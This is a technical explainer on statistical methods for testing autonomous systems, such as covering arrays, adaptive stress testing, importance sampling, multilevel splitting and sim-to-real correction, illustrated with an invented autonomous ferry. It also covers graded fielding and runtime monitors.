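Some evidence links these measures to performance. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which data sets with greater coverage produced better models, and *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) uses set difference coverage to predict classification errors. Larger data sets also tend to have greater coverage, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of images constant. A model may still do badly on a combination that appeared in training, or well on one that did not.

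### One trial per combination

In many ordinary programs, the same input always produces the same output, so one test can show whether a particular input works. One ferry crossing in fog and heavy traffic shows much less about how the ferry handles that combination, because fog and heavy traffic can produce many different scenes. By the zero-failure rule, one trial without a failure gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%.

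Repeating the tests can provide a failure rate, but it undoes much of the reduction in testing. Suppose the operator had an array of 33 tests and wanted to show that the failure rate for each three-way combination, taken separately, was below 1 in 100. Running the whole array 299 times without a failure would be enough if the trials were independent, but it would take 9,867 crossings, or about eight months. The result would still apply only to the settings of the other factors that the array included.

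The operator also cannot use the share of failed tests as the ferry's failure rate in service, because combinations that are rare in service appear much more often in a covering array.

The cause of a failed test may not be obvious, because a single test of the 34-switch panel includes 5,984 three-way combinations, any of which might be responsible. If the system always responds the same way to the same conditions, the tester can rule out combinations that also appear in successful tests. But the ferry may pass one trial of a dangerous combination by luck.

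### Levels and missing factors

To put a continuous condition such as visibility into an array, the tester must divide it into levels. The usual method is to find ranges within which the program should behave the same way, then test a value from each range and the values at the boundaries. For example, a cash machine may be meant to allow withdrawals of up to $300, but the programmer wrote the rule as "less than 300". Tests at $200 and $305 would miss the mistake, but a test at exactly $300 would reveal it.

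The tester knew to try $300 because it was in the specification. No specification gives the visibility at which the ferry's detector starts to miss kayaks, and that distance may depend on the kayak's colour. An array with visibility levels of 200 metres and 2 kilometres would fully cover visibility on paper, but its tests could miss a failure that occurs only around 700 metres. The crewless search-and-rescue vessel had a patch of failures so narrow that hardly any choice of levels would have included it. More levels would help with wider patches, but going from three levels to six would multiply the minimum number of four-way tests by 16.

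Coverage also depends on the tester's list of factors. An array can include every combination of the listed factors and still use only white-hulled boats, just as the car that learned to follow kerbs could pass every test on kerbed roads. In the crash with the white truck, an array would have helped only if the testers had thought to vary the truck's colour and the brightness of the sky. Because tests with 100% coverage can still miss something important, operators should publish the list of factors and levels along with the coverage figure.

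### Order and timing

An ordinary covering array specifies the conditions in each test but not their order, which can matter. For example, the ferry might cope if its radar failed after a kayak appeared but not if the radar failed first, because the detector would then never have had a good position for the kayak.

A sequence covering array of strength t is a set of tests that includes any t events in every possible order, though other events may come between them. For strength 2, two tests are always enough, because the second can reverse the order of the first. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but Kuhn and colleagues covered every order of any three events in 14 tests and of any four in 72. They also describe a laptop system that operators had to start and connect to five devices by hand. The eight steps had about 7,000 valid and distinct orders, and the testers used 19.

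These arrays do not control the time between events. A kayak that appears two seconds after the radar fails poses a different problem from one that appears 40 seconds after the failure. The operator could make the interval a factor with levels of, say, 2, 10 and 40 seconds, but each pair of events might need its own interval. Skippers also respond to the ferry, so the tester may be unable to produce the planned order of events. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that covering combinations might be less effective for real-time software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. The warning applies to the ferry's software because its predictions depend on each vessel's earlier positions.

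## Finding rare failures and estimating their frequency

A covering array spreads tests over the listed conditions without adjusting for which ones earlier results suggest are dangerous. A tester looking for rare failures can do better by using each result to choose the next test. Suppose such a search runs 1,000 simulated ferry crossings and finds 50 near misses. (All the ferry's figures in this section are invented.) Because the search deliberately chose difficult crossings, 5% is not a valid estimate of the ferry's near-miss rate in service. Finding a failure and estimating how often it occurs in service are separate tasks that need different methods.

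A developer needs examples of failures to repair them, while an operator who has to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 needs an estimate of that rate. Developers also need rates to decide which repairs are worth making. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40°C, which nobody needs to repair because those conditions can't occur together. They want people who know the operating environment to rule out impossible cases and estimate how likely the others are.

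### One loop for finding failures

Most search methods repeatedly choose a scenario, run it in a simulator, score how close the system came to failing, and use the score to choose the next scenario. If the score is the closest distance to another vessel, a crossing that passes at 45 metres is a more promising place to search than one that passes at 200 metres. Recording only whether a near miss occurred would give thousands of crossings without one the same score, leaving no basis for choosing which to explore further.

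| Step | Adaptive stress testing | Bayesian optimisation | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Disturbances at every moment of a run | Conditions for a whole run | Conditions for a whole run |
| Score | Miss distance and likelihood of the disturbances | Miss distance | Mission and safety results |
| Update | Values of the choices tried so far | Statistical model of the score | Map of where results change |
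| Result | Likeliest failure found | Worst case found | Pairs of similar runs with different outcomes |

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in failure. At each time step, their software chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a turn by another vehicle. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and comes to favour those that earn the highest total reward. The rewards are:

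- at each step, the logarithm of the likelihood of the chosen disturbance
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the system failed, or minus the miss distance if it did not

Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so once the software has found a failure, it can raise its reward only by finding a more likely way for the system to fail. Suppose the ferry has a near miss either if a kayaker makes a sudden turn, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance, or if the detector misses a boat in five consecutive frames, with a 1 in 10 chance for each frame. The logarithms are −6.9 for the turn and 5 × −2.3, or −11.5, for the missed frames, so the software would report the kayaker's turn.

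That ranking depends on the model of disturbances. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time. In the earlier example, where glare lasts from frame to frame, five misses in a row had a probability of about 1 in 24, which would make the detector by far the more likely cause. The tester could correct the ranking by including the glare in the simulator's state, because the method lets the likelihood of a disturbance depend on that state.

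Many simulators do not reveal their internal state, so the researchers control the random numbers instead. A simulator generates its random events from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same events. The software chooses a seed for each time step and can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. The seeds form a branching tree, and at each branch the software chooses the one with the highest value of:

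estimated reward + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of visits to that branch, n is the number of times the software has tried that seed, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is larger for seeds the software has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too early on a promising route.

The simulator only has to report the likelihood of each step, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. This let the researchers test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, even though they had only compiled software. They searched for near mid-air collisions in encounters between two and three aircraft and reported their findings to the developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and replaced the tree search with a neural network. The neural network found more probable failures with less computation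 than the tree search, but the paper left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to future work.

A related method compares two versions of a system by running two simulators in parallel and rewarding disturbances that make the new version fail while the old one succeeds. The ferry's operator could use this before replacing the detector, because replaying the old detector's failures would not reveal situations that only the new one handles badly.

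Searching for likely failures also keeps the results relevant. Another car can always swerve in front of the car under test so late that a crash is unavoidable, and a search that ignored likelihood could keep returning crashes of this kind. But the most likely route to failure may account for only a small share of all failures. If one route has a probability of 1 in a million and 5,000 others each have a probability of 1 in 100 million, the others together are 50 times as likely as the first.

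### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is useful when each simulation is slow. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untested scenario, the model gives a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty, which is small near tested scenarios and larger further away. The software then runs the scenario most likely to give a worse result than any so far.

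Suppose the closest pass in the ferry's simulations so far is 30 metres. The model gives these predictions for two untested scenarios:

| Scenario | Predicted closest distance | Standard deviation | Chance of less than 30 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fog, one tug | 45 metres | 5 metres | 0.1% |
| Low sun, two kayaks | 70 metres | 25 metres | 5.5% |

The software would run the kayak scenario, although its predicted distance is greater, because that prediction is much less certain. If the ferry then passed at 72 metres, the uncertainty around that scenario would shrink and the software would search elsewhere.

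Like a factorial design, the model assumes that behaviour changes smoothly between tested points. If a learned detector fails in a narrow range between two of them, the model will make a wrong prediction there with low uncertainty, and the search will be unlikely to test that range. The 5.5% describes the model's uncertainty, so the operator cannot use it as the ferry's near-miss rate.

### Searching for performance boundaries

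The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) for military test ranges. RAPT looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the outcome. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives an example in which a simulated underwater vehicle heads for a waypoint. Moving an obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's scale made the vehicle abandon the waypoint instead of colliding with the obstacle. Live trials are expensive, so the laboratory wants to run them near such boundaries rather than where the outcome is already clear.

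*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of RAPT that also used a Gaussian process. This version chose scenarios where the model's predictions were uncertain and the predicted score changed steeply. On mathematical test functions with known boundaries, it covered nearly all of a boundary in under half as many runs as a standard method that spreads samples evenly.

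Later versions compare each untested point with its nearest tested neighbours. They favour points whose neighbours had different outcomes and are far away. The software then sorts the results into groups with similar outcomes and pairs scenarios that lie close together but belong to different groups. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, compared the methods on a test function with three inputs:

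| Search method | Share of the first 3,000 samples near a boundary | Samples needed to cover 90% of the boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread samples | 3.5% | 26,200 |
| Gaussian process | 7.4% | 21,300 |
| Nearest neighbours | 12.2% | 12,100 |

The advantage was smaller on a more realistic problem. Mullins simulated an underwater vehicle with 18 variable conditions and submitted a million runs for each of two methods. The adaptive search found more of the rarer kinds of boundary than evenly spread samples did, but its pairs of scenarios were only 4% to 8% closer together. Irrelevant conditions cause part of the difficulty. When Mullins added inputs with no effect to a test function, the nearest-neighbour method lost about 90% of its precision, while a version that first estimated which inputs mattered lost about 15%.

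Boundary pairs can reveal how a machine makes decisions. In one pair, the vehicle completed its mission only when it had less time to transmit data. The shorter time limit made it abandon a blocked route sooner, which left enough fuel for the remaining tasks. It then broke a safety rule by crossing a forbidden area on the way home. A search for the closest approach to an obstacle could easily have missed this behavior.

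Random variation makes boundaries harder to find, because the same scenario may succeed once and fail the next time. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley found that with enough noise, the adaptive search did no better than evenly spread samples. In their vehicle simulation, errors in the navigation system eventually made almost every scenario look like a boundary. Using continuous measurements, such as the distance from a waypoint, kept the boundaries distinct. They stayed in the same place even when the vehicle consistently missed its target, so a stable boundary is evidence that the vehicle makes consistent decisions, but those decisions may still be unsafe.

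In November 2017, the laboratory tried RAPT's scenarios on a real underwater vehicle. The team had simulated 120,000 scenarios but could make only 24 runs on the water, so it chose five boundary pairs. In two pairs, the vehicle behaved as predicted. A third pair showed the expected boundary, although the vehicle's later route differed. In the other two, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team adjusted the conditions. The simulation's tide data bore almost no relation to the real currents. The trial is encouraging evidence that boundary search can find informative live tests, but it does not provide a failure rate, because the team chose all the scenarios for being near a boundary.

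The Department of Defense now recommends automated boundary testing for choosing live trials and names RAPT among the available tools. It warns that the method needs sufficiently representative simulations. A boundary search can also miss a small, isolated patch of failures, because its edge is no easier to find than the patch itself.

### Why plain simulation takes 100 million runs

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios at random from the operational distribution, run them and count the failures. If the true rate is p, then N independent runs produce about Np failures. The relative error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true rate, is:

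√((1 − p) / (Np)), or about 1 / √(Np) when p is small

A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. Suppose the ferry collides with another vessel on one crossing in a million. The tester would need about 100 million simulated crossings. At one second each, these would take more than three years on one computer, or about 28 hours on 1,000 computers.

The zero-failure rule requires only about 3 million runs to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, but it tests the rate against a limit without estimating it. Determining whether a new planner reduces collisions by 20% requires an estimate of the rate itself.

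### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the simulation, then corrects for this in the calculation. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in service and g(x) its probability in the simulation. Let I(x) be 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The failure rate in service is the sum of f(x)I(x) over all scenarios. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

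p = Σ f(x) I(x) = Σ g(x) × [f(x) / g(x)] × I(x)

The last expression is the average value of [f(x) / g(x)] × I(x) when scenarios occur with probability g(x). The tester can therefore draw N scenarios from g and estimate the rate as:

estimated p = (1 / N) × Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), where w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

The weight w corrects for how much more or less often the scenario occurs in simulation than in service. The estimate is right on average if g gives some chance to every scenario in which the system could fail in service.

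Suppose a search has found that the ferry may hit a kayak that cuts across its bow in low sun. This situation occurs on 1 crossing in 10,000 and leads to a collision 1 time in 100, so it causes a collision on 1 crossing in a million. The tester runs 20,000 simulated crossings and includes the situation in half of them.

| | Kayak cuts across in low sun | All other crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Share in service | 0.01% | 99.99% |
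| Share in simulation | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.0002 | About 2 |
| Simulated crossings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Collisions | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or 1 in a million, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision. The reduction in runs depends on knowing where the collisions occur, so testers often search for failures before estimating their rate.

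Weights become harder to control when the tester changes probabilities at every time step, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose the tester raises the chance of a detector miss from 10% to 50% in each of 20 frames. Each frame without a miss has a weight of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, so a run with no misses has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. If such a run ended in a collision for another reason, it would outweigh all the other collisions. Drawing 10% of runs from the ordinary distribution prevents this, because every scenario then has at least a tenth of its usual probability and no weight can exceed 10.

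### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. Suppose the ferry passes within 60 metres of another vessel on 1 crossing in 10. Of those crossings, 1 in 10 comes within 40 metres, 1 in 10 of those comes within 30 metres, and so on through six levels, the last of which is a collision. The collision rate is then 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million crossings.

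The tester first simulates ordinary crossings and saves the state of each one that comes within 60 metres. The tester then starts new runs from copies of those states, with fresh random numbers, and records how many come within 40 metres. The tester repeats this for every level and multiplies the six proportions to estimate the collision rate. This method does not require knowing in advance which conditions cause collisions, and the runs need no weights because each one follows the ordinary probabilities from its starting point.

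To find the number of runs, suppose that the samples at each level are independent. With n runs and a probability of 0.1, the squared relative error at one level is (1 − 0.1) / (0.1n), or 9/n. For a product of independent estimates, the squared relative errors approximately add up, so six levels give 54/n. A relative error of 10% requires:

54 / n = 0.1², so n = 5,400

Six levels of 5,400 runs make 32,400 runs in total. Plain simulation would need about 3,000 times as many. Later runs also need less computation because they start partway through a crossing.

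In practice the samples are not independent, since many copies descend from the same earlier run, so the true error is larger. Splitting also needs enough chance events to occur after each copy is made. If everything that matters is fixed at the start of a crossing, all copies of a run will end the same way. The tester then has to make small random changes to the starting conditions, in a way that preserves the probabilities those conditions have in service.

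### Accelerated tests of automated cars

Shuo Feng and colleagues (Nature, 2023) used importance sampling to speed up the testing of automated cars. In their simulation, the surrounding vehicles normally drove as people do, but at critical moments a neural network raised the chance that one of them would make a dangerous manoeuvre. The researchers then weighted the results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. Changing the traffic only at selected moments helps to limit how much the weights vary, because the other moments each have a weight of 1.

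Training the network was difficult because crashes are so rare that most driving data contain nothing useful about them. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the data and joined the critical ones together, a method they called dense reinforcement learning. They reported that the resulting tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary ones.

The researchers checked the accelerated crash rates against ordinary simulation. They also drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while its software received simulated traffic. The comparison supports the weighting method, but it cannot show that the crash rate is right for public roads, because both calculations used the same model of how people drive. The track tests added a real vehicle and real roads, but the other drivers were still simulated.

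### Confident estimates that are wrong

An estimate can have a small margin of error and still be wrong because it omits a failure that nobody has found. Suppose the ferry also has a software fault that causes a collision on 1 in a million of its other crossings. The true collision rate is then about 2 in a million. The importance-sampling test includes 10,000 of those other crossings, so it has a 99% chance of missing the fault. If it does, the tester would report a rate of 1 in a million with a relative error of 10%, although the true rate is about twice as high.

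In the remaining 1% of cases, the fault causes a collision with a weight of 2. That adds 2 / 20,000, or 100 in a million, to the estimate, raising it to about 101 in a million, which is about 50 times too high. Over many repetitions, the low and high estimates would average to the right answer, but the operator has only one estimate.

Testers can detect an estimate that depends on a few runs by calculating the effective sample size from the weights of the failures:

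effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size is 100 when there are 100 collisions of equal weight. If the fault adds one collision with a weight of 2, which is 99% of the total weight, the effective sample size drops to about 1. The tester should treat this as a discovery, study the new collision and design another simulation that produces more collisions like it. But if the simulation had missed the fault, the effective sample size would still be a reassuring 100.

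For splitting, the tester can do the equivalent check by tracing each collision back to the first level. If 540 collisions at the last level all descend from three of the original runs, the estimate is based on only those three. The tester can also repeat the whole calculation with new random numbers and see whether the answers vary more than the stated error allows.

Repetition can also reveal a missed region. Suppose the simulator decides at the start of each crossing whether a kayak will cut across in low sun. There is a 58% chance that none of the first 5,400 crossings will include such a kayak, in which case none of the later copies can include one either. Among 20 repetitions, some would almost certainly include the kayak and others would not, so their estimates would differ widely. Repetition helps much less with the software fault, since 20 repetitions of the importance-sampling test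 would have only an 18% chance of finding it.

A better check for the fault is to run ordinary simulated crossings, chosen without regard to the failures already found. By the zero-failure rule, 3 million of these without an unfamiliar kind of collision would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of all such collisions is at most 1 in a million, but this takes far more work than the original 20,000 runs. With only 30,000 ordinary crossings, the upper limit would be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the estimated collision rate. An operator who reported only the estimate would hide most of the uncertainty.

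Comparing two different searches takes less effort and gives an estimate of how many kinds of failure remain unfound. Suppose one search finds 12 kinds of failure, another finds 10, and 8 kinds appear in both lists. If the searches are independent and all kinds are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. The two searches have found 14 of these, so about one is missing. If only 3 kinds appeared in both lists, the estimate would be 40, of which 21 would be missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because searches that use the same score tend to overlook the same failures, and some failures are harder to find than others. The tester can also plant known faults in the software and count how many each search finds.

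None of these checks can detect an error in the assumed operational distribution. If kayaks cut across in low sun on 3 crossings in 10,000 instead of 1, these collisions are three times as common as estimated, however many simulations the tester runs. With importance sampling, the tester can easily correct the estimate by changing the weight from 0.0002 to 0.0006 and recalculating the rate from the same 20,000 runs, provided someone saved the conditions and outcome of each run.

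## Combining simulation, live trials and service records

Errors in a simulator affect any failure rate estimated from it. Live trials avoid that problem, but they cost so much that an operator may be able to afford only a hundred. Service records for an autonomous ferry don't exist until it is carrying passengers. An operator can learn more from all three sources by using a few live trials to measure the simulator's error.

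### Correcting a simulator with matched trials

A matched pair consists of one live trial and one simulated trial under the same conditions. The tester records the weather, the tide and the courses of the other boats on a staged live crossing, then reproduces them in the simulator. The corrected estimate is:

average over many simulations + average of (live result − simulated result) over the matched pairs

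Suppose the ferry succeeds if it stays at least 60 metres from every other boat, and that it does so on 90% of 10,000 simulated crossings. The operator also makes 100 matched pairs. (All the ferry's figures in this section are invented.)

| | Succeeds live | Fails live |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 79 | 9 |
| Fails in simulation | 3 | 9 |

Of the 100 paired crossings, 88 succeed in simulation and 82 succeed live, so the average difference is −6 percentage points. Adding this difference to the uncorrected estimate of 90% gives a corrected estimate of 84%.

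The live and simulated results disagree in 12 pairs. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the average of their squares is 0.12, so their variance is 0.12 − 0.06², or 0.1164. The standard error of the estimate is:

√(0.1164 / 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 3.4 points

The 100 live trials alone would give 82% with a standard error of 3.8 points. Reaching 3.4 points without a simulator would take about 126 live trials, so the 10,000 simulated crossings reduced the error as much as about 26 more live trials would have. A million simulated crossings would reduce it hardly any further, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the 100 pairs.

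The gain depends on whether the simulator gets individual crossings right. With the same averages of 88% and 82%, the number of disagreements could be anywhere from 6 to 30:

| Pairs that disagree | Standard error | Live trials that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 points | 258 |
| 12 | 3.4 points | 126 |
| 16 | 4.0 points | 94 |
| 26 | 5.1 points | 57 |

If the simulated results were unrelated to the live ones, about 26 disagreements would occur. The correction would then do harm, and the operator would do better to ignore the simulator.

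A weight w on the simulated results avoids this:

live average + w × (average over many simulations − simulated average in the pairs)

Setting w to 1 gives the estimate of 84%. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight, which is about 0.64 for the ferry and gives 83.3%. With n pairs, k further simulations and a correlation of ρ between live and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is then:

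(1 / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)) × variance of the live results

The correlation in the ferry's pairs is 0.55, so the standard error is 3.2 points. If the correlation were zero, the best weight would also be zero, and the estimate would use only the live trials.

### Savings in robot and driving tests

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues used the corrected estimator to test a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a single photograph. In each analysis they used 60 matched pairs and hundreds or thousands of further simulations.

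| Control software | Correlation between live and simulated scores | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to put a tomato on a plate | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, three easier starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

With the tomato software, 700 simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 points. In the three easier positions, the robot did well with nearly everything, and the simulator could not predict the small remaining differences. A simulator can therefore be useful for one set of conditions but not another, even with the same robot and software.

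Luo and colleagues found a much larger saving in a driving test at intersections, where they measured the distance to the nearest vehicle. Their simulator rebuilt scenes from recorded drives, and its results had a correlation of 0.995 with the real ones. With 138 pairs and 781 further simulations, they matched the precision of 807 live samples. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulations made almost no difference. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the robot's 200 pairs to learn to better predict live results from simulated ones. They say the same improvement would have taken 38% more live tests without a simulator, but the variance they report fell by only 6%, which about 6% more tests would also achieve.

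Testers can also reduce the number of trials they need by changing how they analyze the results or score each trial. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulated results to place a bet before each live result, then rule out values of the true average that would make the winnings implausibly large. They report intervals about 52% narrower than those from other methods, or 32% narrower with 30 or fewer live samples. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, a difference that takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish can take only 18 if testers use a sequential test and score how far the robot got through the task.

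These methods save few live crossings when failures are rare. If the ferry has a near miss on 1 crossing in 1,000, 100 pairs will probably include none, either live or in simulation. Every difference will then be zero, so the usual formula will give the correction a standard error of zero, as if the simulator were perfect. By the zero-failure rule, 100 pairs without a disagreement exclude only disagreement rates above about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 such pairs, as many live crossings as the operator would need without a simulator. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that remain valid in small samples, which prevents a false standard error of zero but does not make up for having too few pairs.

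The pairs and the additional simulations must also come from the same mixture of conditions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same estimator for robot arms, describes drawing one list of test scenes and randomly choosing which to try live. Badithela and colleagues could not do this because no large collection of real objects with matching digital models existed. They took their additional simulated objects from a public library and removed those unlike anything in the real set, so their results depend on how well the two collections match.

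### The circular problem of validating a simulator

When a machine uses an opaque network, nobody can check that a simulator includes everything that affects the machine's decisions, because the tests are supposed to discover what affects them. Porter and colleagues call this a catch-22. Live trials don't easily solve the problem, because testers generally expect to use a simulator to get those trials approved as safe.

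The corrected estimator avoids part of the problem because it compares results without anyone having to explain them. If the simulator omits glare and the ferry often fails in glare, those failures will appear in the average difference in about the right proportion. But this corrects only the average, and a search for failures inside the same simulator would never find those caused by glare.

Pairs that disagree can help identify what the simulator is missing. If the sun was low in seven of the nine pairs that failed only in the live trial, but in only 20 of the other 91, engineers would have good reason to suspect glare. Once they add glare to the simulator, they need new pairs to measure the remaining error. The old pairs would make the simulator look more accurate than it is, because the engineers used them to improve it.

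A simulator can also match the overall success rate while getting the failures wrong. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven learned simulators, which predict what a robot's camera will see after each action. In one case, the robot picked up a cloth and dropped it, but in the learned simulation it tried to pick up the basket. A developer who relied on that simulation would try to improve the robot's choice of target when the problem was its grip.

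On 20 tasks for two-armed robots, the learned simulators misjudged the rates of planning and handling failures by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. Even the simulator that best tracked overall success was poor at predicting which robots would fail at which stage of a task. When a small change to a scene altered the success rate, 95% of the simulators' results understated the change, so they would be poorly suited to finding performance boundaries. The team used a conventional simulator as the standard for these tasks, so the figures don't include any errors in that simulator.

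Testers can also combine real and simulated parts in one trial. For example, a real vehicle can drive among virtual traffic, or a real onboard computer can process simulated observations (*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, 2026). *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared several such arrangements using a small vehicle indoors. Mixed-reality tests gave the vehicle more realistic sensor input than the more heavily simulated arrangements did, and were no less safe.

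Porter and colleagues suggest a related method for live trials that use stand-ins. A good detector may classify a dummy as a dummy, and the machine may then correctly ignore it. If the detector's output is readable, the tester can change the label from "dummy" to "person" before it reaches the next component. The ferry's operator could do this with an empty kayak on a tow rope. The trial would test the predictor, planner and real steering, but not whether the detector can recognise a person in a kayak.

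### Graded fielding

Some machines are too dangerous to test fully in live trials and too hard to simulate convincingly. Porter and colleagues give the example of a robot neurosurgeon and propose treating such machines like junior doctors, who start with low-risk tasks under supervision. In harder cases, supervisors ask junior doctors what they would do but don't let them act.

In graded fielding, testers certify a machine for its least risky useful task and put it into service for that task alone. When a situation calls for a riskier task, the machine records the decision it would have made without acting on it. Evaluators use these records to decide whether to allow the next task under supervision. For example, a military aircraft might start with reconnaissance and record when it would have jammed a target's electronics. At the next stage it could jam them, but only after a person approved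 each use.

| Stage | What the ferry does | What it only records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers in clear weather and light traffic | Its choices in fog or heavy traffic |
| 2 | Also steers in fog and light traffic, with a captain approving each change of course | Its choices in heavy traffic |
| 3 | Steers in all permitted conditions, with a captain ready to take over | Nothing |

The software for the riskier tasks has to exist in its final form from the start, or the records will describe a different machine.

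Service records show how a system performs in real use, which can differ from how it performs in even a careful trial. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) describes AI systems that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but did not improve detection in ordinary practice. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

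Recorded decisions can reveal many faults. If the detector fails to list a kayak that the captain can see, the operator can learn of the fault without a collision. But the records cannot show what would have happened if the ferry had acted on the system's decisions. If the system would have turned left where the captain slowed down, a yacht's skipper who saw the turn might have stopped, sped up or turned the same way. The records contain only the skipper's response to the captain. They also never show the system trying to recover from its own mistakes, because the captain controls the ferry and those mistakes are never carried out.

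Evaluators know the outcome of a crossing only if the ferry would have done the same as the captain throughout. Suppose that is true of 90% of the recorded crossings, and none of those included a near miss. Evaluators still don't know how the other 10% would have ended, so they cannot rule out a near-miss rate of 1 in 10 using the records alone. A simulation with reactive skippers could continue each crossing from the point of disagreement, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated skippers were.

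Once the ferry is steering under supervision, others on the water respond to what it actually does. But when the captain intervenes, nobody can know whether the ferry would have corrected itself. Counting every intervention as a failure is cautious, provided the captain is alert enough to intervene when necessary.

Evidence about rare conditions also builds up slowly. In the ordinary year, 5% of crossings, or 730, take place in fog. Even if all of them were clean and independent, they would support a claim of only about 1 in 244 for fog. Waymo could build its record faster because it had a fleet on the road.

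### What an update does to earlier evidence

These records lose some of their value when engineers change the software. Porter and colleagues advise against military systems that keep learning in service, because every change could make the system worse and would require new tests. They propose saving unusual experiences, using them to retrain the system in batches, and testing each retrained version before release. But if the ferry received an update every month, each version would make only about 1,200 crossings, fewer than the 2,995 clean crossings that the operator's claim requires.

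The operator therefore needs an argument for reusing earlier results. If engineers replace only the detector, different kinds of evidence need different arguments.

| Earlier evidence | What the operator can reuse | Argument required |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of engines and steering | All of it | The new software gives commands within the range tested |
| Planner's results on invented paths | The result for each path | The planner and its settings are unchanged, and the old tests include the paths it will now receive |
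| Predictor's average score on the old detector's lists | Little, until the tester recalculates it | The tests include the new detector's typical errors |
| Old detector's score | The images but not the score | The images still represent what the ferry will see |
| Clean crossings by the whole ferry | Those on which both versions would have acted alike | A comparison of every command |

To make the comparison in the last row, the tester runs the new software on the recorded images from each old crossing. If the software gives the same commands at the same times throughout, it would have taken the ferry along the same course and received the same images, so the old outcome still counts. Once a command differs, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

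Suppose the old version made 6,000 crossings without a near miss, and the new version would have given the same commands on 90% of them. The old record supports a limit of 1 in 2,000 on near misses during crossings where the versions agree. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 1,000, the remaining crossings can add another 1 in 2,000. They make up a tenth of the total, so their own rate can be as high as 1 in 200, and supporting that takes 598 clean crossings. (The confidence that both limits hold is at least 90%.)

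Testing only on crossings where the versions differ takes 598 crossings, a fifth of the 2,995 needed to start again, but this saves time only if the operator can predict which crossings those are. The operator can schedule the trials for wet days if the versions differ mainly in rain. If the differences are scattered at random, the ferry would have to make about 6,000 ordinary crossings to collect 598 where the versions differ, and starting again would be quicker.

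Two neural networks will also rarely give exactly the same commands, so the tester has to set a tolerance, such as half a degree of heading, and use the physics of the ferry to argue that smaller differences do not matter.

Luo and colleagues propose using records of an earlier version in place of simulations in their estimator, but they did not test this in any of their three experiments. The operator would need matched pairs of crossings by the old and new versions. This may work for staged crossings, where crewed boats can repeat the same courses, but two ordinary crossings never have quite the same traffic, so the correlation between their results would probably be weak.

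### A monitor that can take over

Much of this evidence has to cover learned components that nobody fully understands. A runtime monitor can reduce what the operator has to show about them. It is a simple program that watches for a few dangerous conditions and takes control if one occurs. The Department of Defense lists this approach, known as runtime assurance, among its recommended methods. Porter and colleagues describe a monitor that the US Air Force is developing, which takes over from a drone's less tested software if the drone does something forbidden, such as leaving a permitted area.

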